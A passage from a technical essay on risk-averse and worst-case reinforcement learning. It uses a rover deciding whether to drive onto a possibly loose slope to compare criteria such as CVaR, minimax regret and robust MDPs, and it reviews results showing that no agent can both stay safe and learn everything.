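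### Caution and probing

A cautious agent may also stop learning because it looks only one step ahead. Control engineers know this problem from systems whose response to an input is uncertain. Suppose that an input $u$ produces an output $y = bu$ plus some noise, and that the controller wants an output of 1. It does not know the gain $b$, but it has an estimate $\hat b$ with variance $P$. To make the expected squared error of the next output as small as possible, it should choose

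$$u = \frac{\hat b}{\hat b^2 + P}.$$

With an estimate of 1 and a variance of 0.1, the input is about 0.91. With a variance of 10, it is about 0.09. Using a smaller input when the variance is high makes sense for a single step, but the noise hides the effect of a small input. The information that one observation gives about $b$ is proportional to $u^2$, so the controller learns about a hundred times more slowly at the higher variance, even though it has much more to learn. If the gain also drifts over time, the controller can get stuck with inputs close to zero, which engineers call turn-off.

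The controller in this example minimizes an average, so turn-off can also occur under average-case criteria, but worst-case criteria can make it more abrupt. Suppose the gain is unknown but is either 1 or −1. Any nonzero input pushes the output the wrong way in one of the two models, so a controller that minimizes the worst error of the next step applies zero input. It then observes only noise and learns nothing about the gain.

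If the controller instead plans ten steps ahead, and we ignore noise for simplicity, doing nothing has a squared error of 1 at every step, for a total of 10. A test input of 0.1 has a squared error of at most 1.21 and reveals the sign of the gain, so the controller can hit the target at every later step. Testing therefore reduces the worst-case total from 10 to 1.21, and a worst-case controller that accounts for future learning runs the test.

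Dual control, the study of actions that both steer a system and reveal how it works, dates back to the 1960s. Umenberger, Schön and colleagues (2019) recount in *Robust exploration in linear quadratic reinforcement learning* that early researchers in the field established that a controller has to balance caution with probing, which means deliberately choosing inputs that generate information. Exact solutions required dynamic programming over every state of information the controller might reach, which was practical only in special cases.

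Umenberger and colleagues developed an approximate method for linear systems, in which the next state is

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the input, and $w_t$ is random noise. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown to the controller, which is designed to minimize its cost in the worst plausible system. The cost grows with the square of the state and of the input. The method has four parts.

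1. From the data so far, the controller calculates its best estimates of $A$ and $B$ and a region around them that contains the true values with a probability of, for example, 95%.
2. It divides the remaining time into intervals and chooses a policy for each. A policy has the form $u_t = Kx_t + \Sigma^{1/2}e_t$, where $Kx_t$ is ordinary feedback and the second term is random excitation, with a size and direction set by $\Sigma$.
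3. It predicts how much the data from each interval will shrink the region. If a matrix $D$ describes how tightly the data confine the estimates, each observation adds a multiple of $z_tz_t^\top$ to $D$, where $z_t$ lists the state and the input together. Larger movements therefore shrink the region more, and only in the directions in which the system moved.
4. It chooses all the policies together to make the sum of the worst-case costs as low as possible. It applies the first policy, collects the data and plans again.

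If the controller were optimized for only the current interval, the best excitation would be zero, because excitation raises the cost. Over several intervals, some excitation now lowers the worst-case cost later, and there is reason to direct it at the parameters that matter most. Umenberger and colleagues stress that reducing uncertainty has no value in itself.

They tested the method in 100 simulated trials on a system with three state variables and two inputs. Each trial lasted 1,000 steps, divided into ten intervals. They compared it with a robust controller that never explored deliberately and with one that added as much random excitation as it could without exceeding the new method's theoretical worst-case cost for the current interval.

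The new method had the lowest total cost. The controller without exploration often did better in the first intervals but fell behind later. The controller with random excitation learned more about the system overall than the new method but still had higher costs, which suggests that much of what it learned was of little use for control. In five further trials with a physical servo motor connected to a simulated system, the new method again did clearly better than random excitation.

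These results refute the general claim that an agent cannot explore while minimizing its worst-case cost. However, they apply to linear systems, which are fairly easy to explore safely. Doubling an input to a linear system doubles its effect, so a small, harmless test shows what a large input would do. A rover cannot test loose ground this way, because driving a short distance onto it does not reliably show what would happen further in. The simulated trials also started with data from 500 short experiments with random inputs, so the first risks had been taken before the trials began. The method also limits only a cost and sets no separate limit on where the system may go.

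The controller also explores partly because of an approximation. When it predicts future data, it assumes that its best estimates will stay the same and that the region will shrink around them, excluding the worst models at the edge. The worst-case rover in version B instead allows for the possibility that the measurement confirms loose ground, in which case it gains nothing from measuring. The approximation is reasonable when the estimates are already good, but a controller that used it would assign a test more value than a strict worst-case calculation would.

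### Data that a robust learner cannot reach

Theorists have also asked how fast an agent can learn a worst-case policy by interacting with its environment. Much of the early theory did not address exploration. According to *ORVIT* (2025), earlier online methods assumed access to policies that already explored the environment well. Other work gave the agent either a data set that already covered the important states or a generative model, which returns a sampled next state for any state and action the agent chooses.

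*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) removes these aids. The agent trains in one environment but is evaluated on the worst environment in a set around that one. The set contains every environment that can be made by moving at most a share $\rho$ of the probability of each transition to other next states. The agent's regret is the difference between the worst-case value of the best policy and that of the policy it used, summed over the training episodes.

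They proved that, for some problems of this kind, the regret of every learning algorithm grows at least in proportion to $\rho H K$, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $K$ is the number of episodes. The average regret per episode therefore never approaches zero.

For example, suppose a rover trains on gravel in missions of 100 steps and earns 1 point per step. In the field, up to 5% of missions may start in mud. One of the rover's two gears works as well in mud as on gravel, and the other earns nothing in mud. The training ground has no mud, so the rover can't learn there which gear is right. If it guesses wrong, its worst-case value is about 5 points too low in every episode, and it is as likely to guess wrong after a million episodes as after the first.

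Lu and colleagues call this the curse of support shift, because the agent must perform in environments that include states that never occur in training. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) proves a similar result for several agents that learn together.

The obstacle in this theorem is the training environment, so the theorem does not prove that worst-case criteria prevent learning. The rover is willing to try anything, but nothing it tries on gravel can produce data about mud. An agent with any other criterion would know just as little about mud. The worst-case criterion only makes this ignorance matter, because the agent is evaluated on environments with mud in them.

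The same paper shows that learning can be efficient when support shift does no damage. Its main condition is that some state has a worst-case value of zero even under the best policy. A state in which the mission has failed for good, with no further reward, is a typical example. The opponent's most harmful move is then to send the agent to that state, where there is nothing left to learn. Under this condition, the number of training episodes that the algorithm needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case value is roughly proportional to

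$$\min\{H,\, 1/\rho\}\cdot\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. Surprisingly, the number falls as the uncertainty set grows. With episodes of 100 steps and $\rho$ at 0.1, the agent needs about a tenth as many episodes as it would to learn the ordinary optimal policy. A strong opponent narrows the gap between the best and the worst states to at most $1/\rho$, so the agent has less to find out.

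*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the special condition with a measure of how much more often the agent may visit a state in deployment than in training. If training reaches a state once in a million episodes and deployment may reach it once in a hundred, the ratio is 10,000. The paper proved that learning becomes exponentially hard in general if this ratio has no limit. In its simulations, the learned policies got worse as the ratio increased.

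Their algorithm, ORBIT, shows most directly that a worst-case criterion does not have to prevent trials. For each state $s$ and action $a$ at step $h$, it calculates

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \min\big\{\mathrm{RB}_h(s,a) + b_h(s,a),\; H-h+1\big\}.$$

The first term, $\mathrm{RB}$, estimates the worst-case value. The bonus $b$ is large for actions the agent has seldom tried and shrinks as data arrive. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so $H-h+1$ is the most the agent could still earn. In the version for the sets that Lu and colleagues studied, the bonus for an untried action is so large that the action gets this maximum value. The agent therefore tries it, as R-MAX would, while it learns to plan for the worst.

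None of this makes the training safe. ORBIT would send the rover of version A onto the slope on the first day. Lu and colleagues, and He and colleagues, consider an agent that trains in a simulator and restarts after every episode, so a wreck in training only gives it another observation.

### When refusing is reasonable

Refusing to learn may be the right choice for the rover in version A, because it can find out about the slope only by driving on it. Refusing loses 20 points if the ground is firm and saves 110 if it is loose. Operators who cannot say whether the chance of loose ground is above or below 15.4% have no good argument that the rover should go. Critics who object that it never learns about the slope have to explain why learning would be worth risking the rover.

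The case for refusing gets weaker as missions get longer. Over a thousand days, a rover that avoids a firm slope loses 2,000 points, and trying the slope has the higher expected return as long as the chance of loose ground is below about 65%. But that calculation counts a wreck only as lost reward. If the slope stood above a village and a slide could kill people, it is not obvious that any number of extra working days would make the trial acceptable.

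That defence does not apply to version B, where the rover refuses a measurement that cannot hurt anyone. A day without pay makes the worst case worse, because the criterion ranks plans by return and does not distinguish lost income from harm. Minimax regret, which compares each plan with the best plan for each model, would accept the measurement.

An agent whose worst-case criterion limits only harm would also measure the ground first. Suppose the operators require the chance of a wreck to be at most 1% in every model, and otherwise maximize expected return. If firm and loose ground are separate models, the limit rules out driving onto the slope on the first day, because a wreck is certain if the ground is loose. It allows the measurement, which cannot cause a wreck in either model. The rover therefore measures, and drives onto the slope only if the ground is firm.

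Premise 4 is therefore too broad. A worst-case agent will never try an action if its uncertainty set includes a model in which the action is certain to be disastrous, a safe alternative exists, and no other evidence can shrink the set. If the agent also applies the worst case to its whole return, it will refuse harmless measurements that cannot improve its return in the worst model. Designers can avoid this second refusal by applying the worst case only to harm. The first refusal remains whenever the only way to learn whether an action is fatal is to take it.

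## Criteria between the average and the worst case

Several criteria lie between expected return and the worst case. Most of them, such as exponential utility, have a parameter that the designer can adjust toward one or the other.

### Ignoring the rarest outcomes

Heger also proposed a criterion in 1994 that ignores a policy's lowest returns as long as their probability is less than a chosen α. It ranks the policy by the lowest remaining return, called the α-value. García and Fernández describe this criterion as less pessimistic than pure worst-case control, because extremely rare scenarios no longer affect the policy.

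Finance has nearly the same quantity under the name value at risk (VaR). For a return $G$, it is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \min\{z : \Pr(G \le z) \ge \alpha\}.$$

With α at 5%, the rover's slope scores 30 under both criteria, as if the ground were certain to be firm, because the 2% chance of a wreck is less than α. The score would be the same even if a wreck lost a million points. With α at 1%, the score drops to −100.

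In version B, a rover that maximizes VaR always picks one of the two extreme plans and never takes the measurement. If α is above 2%, the slope is worth 30 and measuring first is worth 27, so the rover drives straight onto the slope. If α is below 2%, measuring first is worth 9 and the road is worth 10, so it stays on the road.

### The average of the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of a disaster into account. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

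$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(G)\,du.$$

When α is 100%, this is the expected return, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst outcome. On the slope, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 2% in which the rover is lost and another 3% in which it earns 30. Their average is (2 × (−100) + 3 × 30)/5 = −22.

| CVaR level | Slope from the first day | Measure first | Road | Choice in version A | Choice in version B |
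|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −100 | 9 | 10 | Road | Road |
| 5% | −22 | 19.8 | 10 | Road | Measure |
| 20% | 17 | 25.2 | 10 | Slope | Measure |
| 100% | 27.4 | 26.64 | 10 | Slope | Slope |

In version B, the rover measures first at every level between about 2.1% and 74.7%, so the operators have plenty of room for error in choosing the level. In version A, it stays on the road at levels below 13% and drives onto the slope at levels above that, with the full 2% chance of being wrecked.

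CVaR does limit that chance. No ten-day plan returns more than 30, so a plan that wrecks the rover with probability $q$, where $q \le \alpha$, has a CVaR of at most $30 - 130q/\alpha$. The chosen plan must do at least as well as the road, which gives

$$q \le \frac{20}{130}\,\alpha \approx 0.154\,\alpha.$$

At the 5% level, the rover accepts a risk of up to about 0.8%, and at the 20% level up to about 3.1%. This limit covers the whole mission, including the first day, if the operators' probabilities are right. But it only sets how much risk the rover takes, and it loosens as the mission gets longer, because gains still offset harm within the worst 5%. On a hundred-day mission, the slope's CVaR at the 5% level is 140 and the road's is 100, so the version A rover takes the same 2% risk that it refused on a ten-day mission.

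CVaR gives some protection against wrong probabilities. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) explains that CVaR equals the lowest expected return an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities, if it can multiply none of them by more than 1/α. At the 5% level, the adversary can raise the chance of loose ground from 2% to 40%. At the 13% level, it can raise it to 15.4%, the chance at which a rover that maximizes expected return is indifferent between the slope and the road. As with exponential utility, the adversary cannot raise a chance of zero.

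Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained simulated cars with the CVaR level as an adjustable input. The cars had to turn left across traffic or merge onto a highway, and a collision earned a reward of −50. At lower levels, the cars collided less often but took longer, for example because they waited for a wider gap. The researchers had first tried larger collision penalties, such as −1,000, but the cars became overly cautious and often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

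Their method approximates the return by a normal distribution, for which CVaR is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Like variance, this approximation does not distinguish rare large losses from rare large gains. At the 5% level, it gives the rover's slope a CVaR of about −10, but the true value is −22. The slope with an occasional windfall has the same mean and variance, so its estimate is also about −10, although its worst 5% of outcomes all return 24.8.

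### Bad luck and bad models

A designer can also apply these criteria to the agent's uncertainty about models. Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, proposed the percentile criterion as a trade-off between optimism and pessimism about unknown parameters. It looks for the policy with the highest value $y$ that its expected return reaches in all but a fraction ε of the models, weighted by the agent's beliefs:

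$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_p\big(E_{\pi,p}[G] \ge y\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

This is VaR applied to models. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that it becomes the robust criterion at its strictest setting. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly applies CVaR to models, averaging the expected returns of the worst ones.

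The table shows how the four criteria rate the rover's slope when the level is 5%.

| Criterion | Firm or loose ground, with a 2% chance of loose | Known 2% chance of random destruction |
|---|---|---|
| VaR of the return | 30 | 30 |
| CVaR of the return | −22 | −22 |
| Percentile criterion over models | 30 | 27.4 |
| CVaR over models | −22 | 27.4 |

When the probability is known, the two criteria over models and the worst-model criterion all reduce to expected return. Only CVaR of the return keeps the rover off both slopes.

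*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes the percentile criterion's value as a guarantee with confidence 1 − ε. The guarantee holds for the slope, where the operators can be at least 95% confident of a return of 30, but the rover is wrecked in the remaining cases.

The criterion is also NP-hard to optimize in general. The survey reports that Delage and Mannor found a simpler objective whose error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon N^*}$, where $N^*$ is the number of observations of the least-tried action in any state. This result does not cover an agent that still has an untried action, because its $N^*$ is zero. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) approximates the criterion with a robust MDP instead.

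Delage and Mannor also proposed an exploration strategy for agents that can spend money, time or computation to reduce their uncertainty. It fits version B, where the rover can spend a day on a measurement, but not version A, where it has no such option.

### Learning only from the worst runs

So far, the rover has computed its plan from known probabilities, but a deep reinforcement learning agent usually has to estimate CVaR from its own runs. The standard method is a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy a little after each batch of runs. For CVaR, the agent sorts the runs by return and keeps only the worst fraction α, so at the 5% level it discards 95% of its experience. It then changes its policy to make the actions in the remaining runs more or less likely.

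*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) showed that the discarded runs may contain the strategy the agent needs. In the paper's Guarded Maze, an agent loses a point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching a target. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard takes 32 points on average. The short path still has the better average return, but the long path has the better average over its worst 5% of runs (the CVaR at the 5% level).

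The standard method never learned the long path. During training, the agent took this path in up to half of the 400 runs in a batch, but those runs did too well to be among the worst 20. In most batches, the worst 20 runs reached neither the target nor the guard, so they all returned −32. The method weights each of the worst runs by the difference between its return and the cutoff for the worst 5%. Since the cutoff in these batches was also −32, every weight was zero and the policy did not change.

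Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". They proved that the agent is very unlikely to escape it by chance. Suppose that a fraction β of the runs, larger than α, share the same lowest return. With $N$ runs per batch, the probability of escaping within $n$ batches is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

For α = 5%, β = 25% and batches of 400 runs, this is less than one in ten million even after a million batches.

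Unlike a worst-case agent that refuses to try an action, the agent in the maze tried the right path many times and ignored the results.

Their remedy has two parts. The agent starts training at a level of 100%, which is ordinary expected return, and the level is gradually lowered to 5%. Meanwhile, a separate program makes difficult conditions more frequent, for example by posting the guard more often. Both parts were necessary in the maze. With only the gradual schedule, the agent learned the short path, and with only the difficult conditions, it still failed to learn from its successful runs. In a driving game where the agent had to follow an erratic car closely, the full method reduced the average penalty in the worst 1% of runs by 28% compared with the other methods.

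The remedy makes training more dangerous, because the agent starts with no aversion to risk and meets hazards more often than in normal use. This is acceptable in a simulator, and the method requires some control over the training conditions anyway. With a real rover, though, the operators would have to deliberately send an inexperienced agent onto dangerous ground.

### Adding optimism to a cautious learner

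*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ORAC, a method meant to make a cautious agent explore more without changing its final goal. ORAC extends WCSAC, an existing algorithm that maximizes reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate safety cost below a limit. It adds a second policy that the agent uses only to collect data.

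ORAC trains several neural networks to estimate the reward and the cost of each action, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of ignorance. At each step, it makes the following adjustments:

1. It raises the reward estimate and lowers the cost estimate, each by a multiple of the disagreement.
2. If the lowered cost estimate is below the limit, it reduces the weight on cost. If the estimate is above the limit, it increases the weight.
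3. It shifts the cautious policy's usual action toward higher estimated reward and lower estimated cost. A cap limits the size of the shift and falls to zero by the end of training.

One test of ORAC used a version of the Guarded Maze with a cost limit of 5. The long path always costs 4, while the short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one. A small bonus in one corner was meant to encourage agents to explore the long path. With a 15% chance of a guard, WCSAC learned the long path in 60% of training runs and ORAC in all of them. With a 10% chance, the figures were 30% and 80%. The remaining WCSAC agents got stuck and never reached the goal by either path.

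The gains were smaller in two Safety Gymnasium tasks, reaching a goal and pressing the right button. The cost limit was 10, and the table shows costs averaged over the worst half or quarter of the test runs.

| Task and CVaR level | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | Cost, WCSAC | Cost, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 50% | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Goal, 25% | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Button, 50% | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
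| Button, 25% | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

All four differences in reward are smaller than the spread between training runs, and ORAC still exceeded the limit in one case. In a third task, the agent had to keep a building comfortable through random power outages. ORAC earned a somewhat better reward than WCSAC, −1,299 compared with −1,418, and both kept the average cost of the worst 5% of runs within the limit.

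These costs describe the finished policies. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC, like WCSAC, aims for a safe policy at deployment and does not guarantee safe exploration. ORAC is optimistic about cost as well as reward, so when its networks disagree about an action, the agent treats the action as safer than their average estimate suggests. Acting on that optimism could destroy a rover that has never driven on the slope.

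### Minimax regret

Minimax regret removes the worst-case rover's objection to the measurement in version B. For each model, it compares a plan with the best plan for that model, and it picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_\pi \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \Big( \max_{\pi'} E_{\pi',p}[G] - E_{\pi,p}[G] \Big).$$

The best total is 30 if the ground is firm and 10 if it is loose, so the regrets are as follows.

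| Plan | Regret if firm | Regret if loose | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road every day | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Slope from the first day | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Measure first (version B only) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The rover stays on the road in version A and measures first in version B. It does not need to estimate how likely loose ground is, and unlike the worst-case rover, it counts the 20 points it would miss on firm ground as a loss.

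However, minimax regret treats missed reward and destruction as the same kind of loss. On a mission of $D$ days in version A, the largest regret is $2D$ for the road and $D + 100$ for the slope, so the rover drives onto the slope on any mission longer than 100 days, even if the operators are almost certain that the ground is loose. Randomizing makes it less cautious on short missions too. On a ten-day mission, it can reduce its largest expected regret from 20 to 16.9 by taking the slope with probability 15.4%.

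Xu and Mannor applied the criterion to MDPs with uncertain rewards in 2009. Steimle (2021) reports in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* that Ahmed and others later minimized the largest regret across several models. The criterion guarantees a limit on how far the agent's expected return can fall short of the best possible one, but it sets no separate limit on harm.

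### Regret against a trusted policy

Many organizations already have a policy that works reasonably well, such as a hospital's current treatment rules. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call a new policy safe if its true expected return is at least as high as that of this baseline, $\pi_B$. They look for the policy with the largest improvement that holds in every model:

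$$\max_\pi \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \big( E_{\pi,p}[G] - E_{\pi_B,p}[G] \big).$$

The standard robust method uses a stricter test, accepting a new policy only if its worst return is higher than the baseline's best return. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which this test rejects the optimal policy. The agent makes two decisions. It knows the exact consequences of the first, on which the optimal policy earns one point more than the baseline. On the second, both policies take the same action, which earns +10 or −10 depending on the true model.

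| Policy | Return in the good model | Return in the bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Optimal policy | 11 | −9 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The standard test rejects the optimal policy because its return of −9 is lower than the baseline's +10. These returns come from different models, however, and the agent cannot be in both. For the same reason, the test would reject the baseline as a replacement for itself. Petrik and colleagues instead compare the policies within each model. The optimal policy is one point better in both, so they accept it.

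If the true model is in the uncertainty set, the new policy is never worse than the baseline in expected return. This guarantee is useful to a hospital, but any risks in the baseline carry over. The new policy is also computed from data the organization already holds, so no exploration takes place. Finding the exact solution is NP-hard, and the proposed approximate method treats the consequences of the baseline's actions as known.

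With the road as the baseline, this criterion rules out the rover's measurement. Measuring first is 17 points better than the road on firm ground but one point worse on loose ground, so it fails the requirement to be at least as good in every model. The rover would measure first if its operator allowed it to fall one point short of the baseline. Petrik and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent knows exactly what the baseline does, minimizing regret against it is the same as applying the ordinary worst-model criterion.

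### Planning over beliefs

Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, where the state includes everything the agent has observed so far. A policy can therefore specify what to do after each possible observation, and its return includes the benefit of what the agent learns. The rover's plan to measure first and then choose is one such policy.

The method applies CVaR to the total return, so a run can be among the worst because of a bad model, bad luck or both. The adversary splits its factor of 1/α between the two. At the 5% level this factor is 20, so the adversary could make a bad model four times as likely and a run of bad luck in that model five times as likely. The criterion covers the single run in which the agent learns, so the agent is cautious from its first action. As before, this protection depends on the agent's initial beliefs.

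In *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021) also take future data into account, but they reapply the risk measure at every step to the agent's current beliefs about the model.

Applying CVaR once to the total return makes planning harder, because the best action may depend on the whole history. Rigter and colleagues adapted a popular method that tracks the current risk level and works backward from the last step. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that this method can fail to find the best policy, however finely it divides the risk levels.

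The error arises because the method lets the agent choose its action in each state after the adversary has changed the probabilities, whereas in the true problem the agent commits to a policy first.

Suppose a rover starts half of its missions on a plain, where it earns 10, and half in a valley. In the valley, it can take a track that earns 4 or a pass that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability. At the 50% level, the track has a CVaR of 4, the average of the valley missions. The pass has a CVaR of 5, because half of the missions in the worst 50% earn 0 and the other half earn 10. The best possible value is therefore 5, but the method calculates 6.25.

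Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, showed that the value calculated for a policy of this kind is never below its true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also found an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is best at every starting risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for the level needed. According to Hau and colleagues, methods that keep track of the reward collected so far avoid the error, but researchers have considered them inefficient in practice.

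The counterexample refutes the claim that Rigter and colleagues' approach is optimal, but not their experimental results, which measured returns directly. In a navigation task with unknown traffic conditions, planning for expected return gave an average return of 50.16 overall and 5.56 in the worst 3% of runs. Planning at the 3% level raised the average of the worst 3% to 23.51 and lowered the overall average to 29.56.

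In the other task, a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. It does not know its chance of winning a round, but the odds are probably in its favour.

| Planner | Average of the worst 3% | Average of the worst 20% | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 3% | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| CVaR at 20% | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| Expected return | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 |

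At the 3% level, the agent ended with almost exactly the money it started with, so it hardly bet at all. Under its initial beliefs, the first bet has about a 9% (1 in 11) chance of losing. If it bet one unit and then stopped, its worst 3% of runs would all end with 9 units. The agent therefore refuses even this small bet, much as the worst-case rover refuses the measurement, although the bet would tell it a lot about the odds. At the 20% level, it bets, learns and more than quadruples its money on average, but it loses everything in the worst 3% of runs.

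## Why no agent can be sure both of safety and of learning everything

The criteria differ on whether the rover in version A should drive onto the slope, but no criterion can let it use a firm slope without risking a wreck on a loose one.

### Two worlds that look alike

Two environments can give any agent the same observations and rewards, with the same probabilities, until it first takes a certain action. That action is valuable in one environment and fatal in the other. The rover's firm and loose slopes are such a pair.

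Let $q$ be the probability that the agent ever takes the action. Until it does, its observations don't depend on which environment it is in, so neither does its behaviour, and $q$ is the same in both. The agent dies with probability $q$ in the second environment and misses the gain with probability $1-q$ in the first. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

A criterion determines only $q$. The worst-case rover sets it to 0, and the rover that maximizes expected return sets it to 1 if its estimate of the danger is below 15.4%. A faster learning algorithm does no better, because the rover can't learn anything about the slope before it first tries it.

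*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version in which the agent does not know which of two actions is safe. In one environment, the first action gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent keeps taking it, and the second leads permanently to a state where the reward is always 0. In the other environment, the actions swap roles. Every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two environments. Plaut and colleagues call a similar choice the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

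A safe option helps less than one might hope. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can abstain in any round for a reward of 0, or commit to a policy it already has. Suppose that there are $T$ rounds. In the good world every commitment earns 1, and in the bad world every commitment earns $1 - LT$, where $L$ is a positive constant. An agent that never commits misses $T$ points in the good world. An agent that commits even once loses at least $LT - 1$ points in the bad one. If the two worlds are equally likely, the expected regret is at least the smaller of

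$$\frac{T}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{LT-1}{2}.$$

With $L = 1$ and 1,000 rounds, that is about 500 points whatever the agent does.

Only information that arrives before the action can improve matters. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the agent takes the action in the good world and $q_2$ the chance that it does so in the bad one. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of anything the agent might observe before acting. Then $q_1 - q_2$ is at most $d$, and so

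$$q_2 + (1 - q_1) \ge 1 - d.$$

The measurement in version B is always right, so $d$ is 1 and both risks can be zero. If the measurement were right only 90% of the time, $d$ would be 0.8. A rover that acted on it would have a 10% chance of a wreck on loose ground and a 10% chance of missing out on firm ground. Using the majority result of three independent measurements would cut both risks to 2.8%.

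### A guarantee that requires trying everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter prove a much more general result about agents that are certain to eventually act optimally in every computable environment. An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. It may contain traps, change its rules over time and never restart.

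Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_t)$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from step $t$ onward in environment $\nu$, after the history $h_t$, scaled so that the highest possible value is 1. Let $V^*_\nu(h_t)$ be the best value that any policy could have from the same point. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, introduced two standards. Strong asymptotic optimality requires that in every environment of the class, with probability 1,

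$$V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_t) \to 0.$$

Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero.

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays out more often. A weakly optimal agent may play the worse machine on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because these steps become a vanishing share of the total. A strongly optimal agent's probability of playing the worse machine must approach zero. It can still explore forever, for example by playing that machine with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, since the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without bound.

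Both standards compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position, as do the definitions of regret that overlook a wrecked rover's losses. An agent that destroys itself on the first step and earns 0 forever after is therefore asymptotically optimal, as *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out. *AIXIjs* (2017) recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" for this reason.

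The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent can never reach a position from which it earns nearly the maximum reward for the rest of time. The agent may still earn the maximum on infinitely many separate steps.

The theorem also needs a definition of danger. An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following a computable plan for $k$ steps causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The plan, $k$ and $\varepsilon > 0$ must be the same each time. For example, a rover might keep returning to the start of a crumbling ledge, where driving along the ledge for a hundred steps carries a 1% risk of a fatal fall. If no such situation, plan, $k$ and $\varepsilon$ exist, the event has become inaccessible.

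By the theorem, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The paper's title comes from applying this to the agent's own destruction. The agent is either destroyed or incapacitated, which is Cohen, Catt and Hutter's term for an agent whose destruction has become inaccessible. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the conclusion covers only situations that take up a positive share of all steps in the long run.

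The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. For a plan that takes a single step, it goes as follows.

1. Suppose that the agent tries the plan only $n$ times in its whole life, even though the situation keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until try number $n+1$, and that pays the maximum reward forever after that try. This environment is also computable.
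3. The agent never makes that try, so both environments give it the same experience and it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, a value of 1 is one step away every time the situation recurs. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin, so the gap never closes.
5. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the premise.

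The argument extends to longer plans by induction. If each attempt on the ledge has at least a 1% chance of destroying the rover, the rover's chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Because the attempts never end, that chance approaches zero.

The true environment and the imagined one are again two worlds that look the same until the agent takes one particular action. Requiring optimality in the good world forces $q = 1$. The same result holds for a much smaller class of environments. If a rover on an endless mission has to become optimal on both firm and loose ground, it has to drive onto the slope, which destroys it if the ground is loose.

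*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had earlier stated that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal, because an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case one contains "hidden treasure".

### Objections to the theorem

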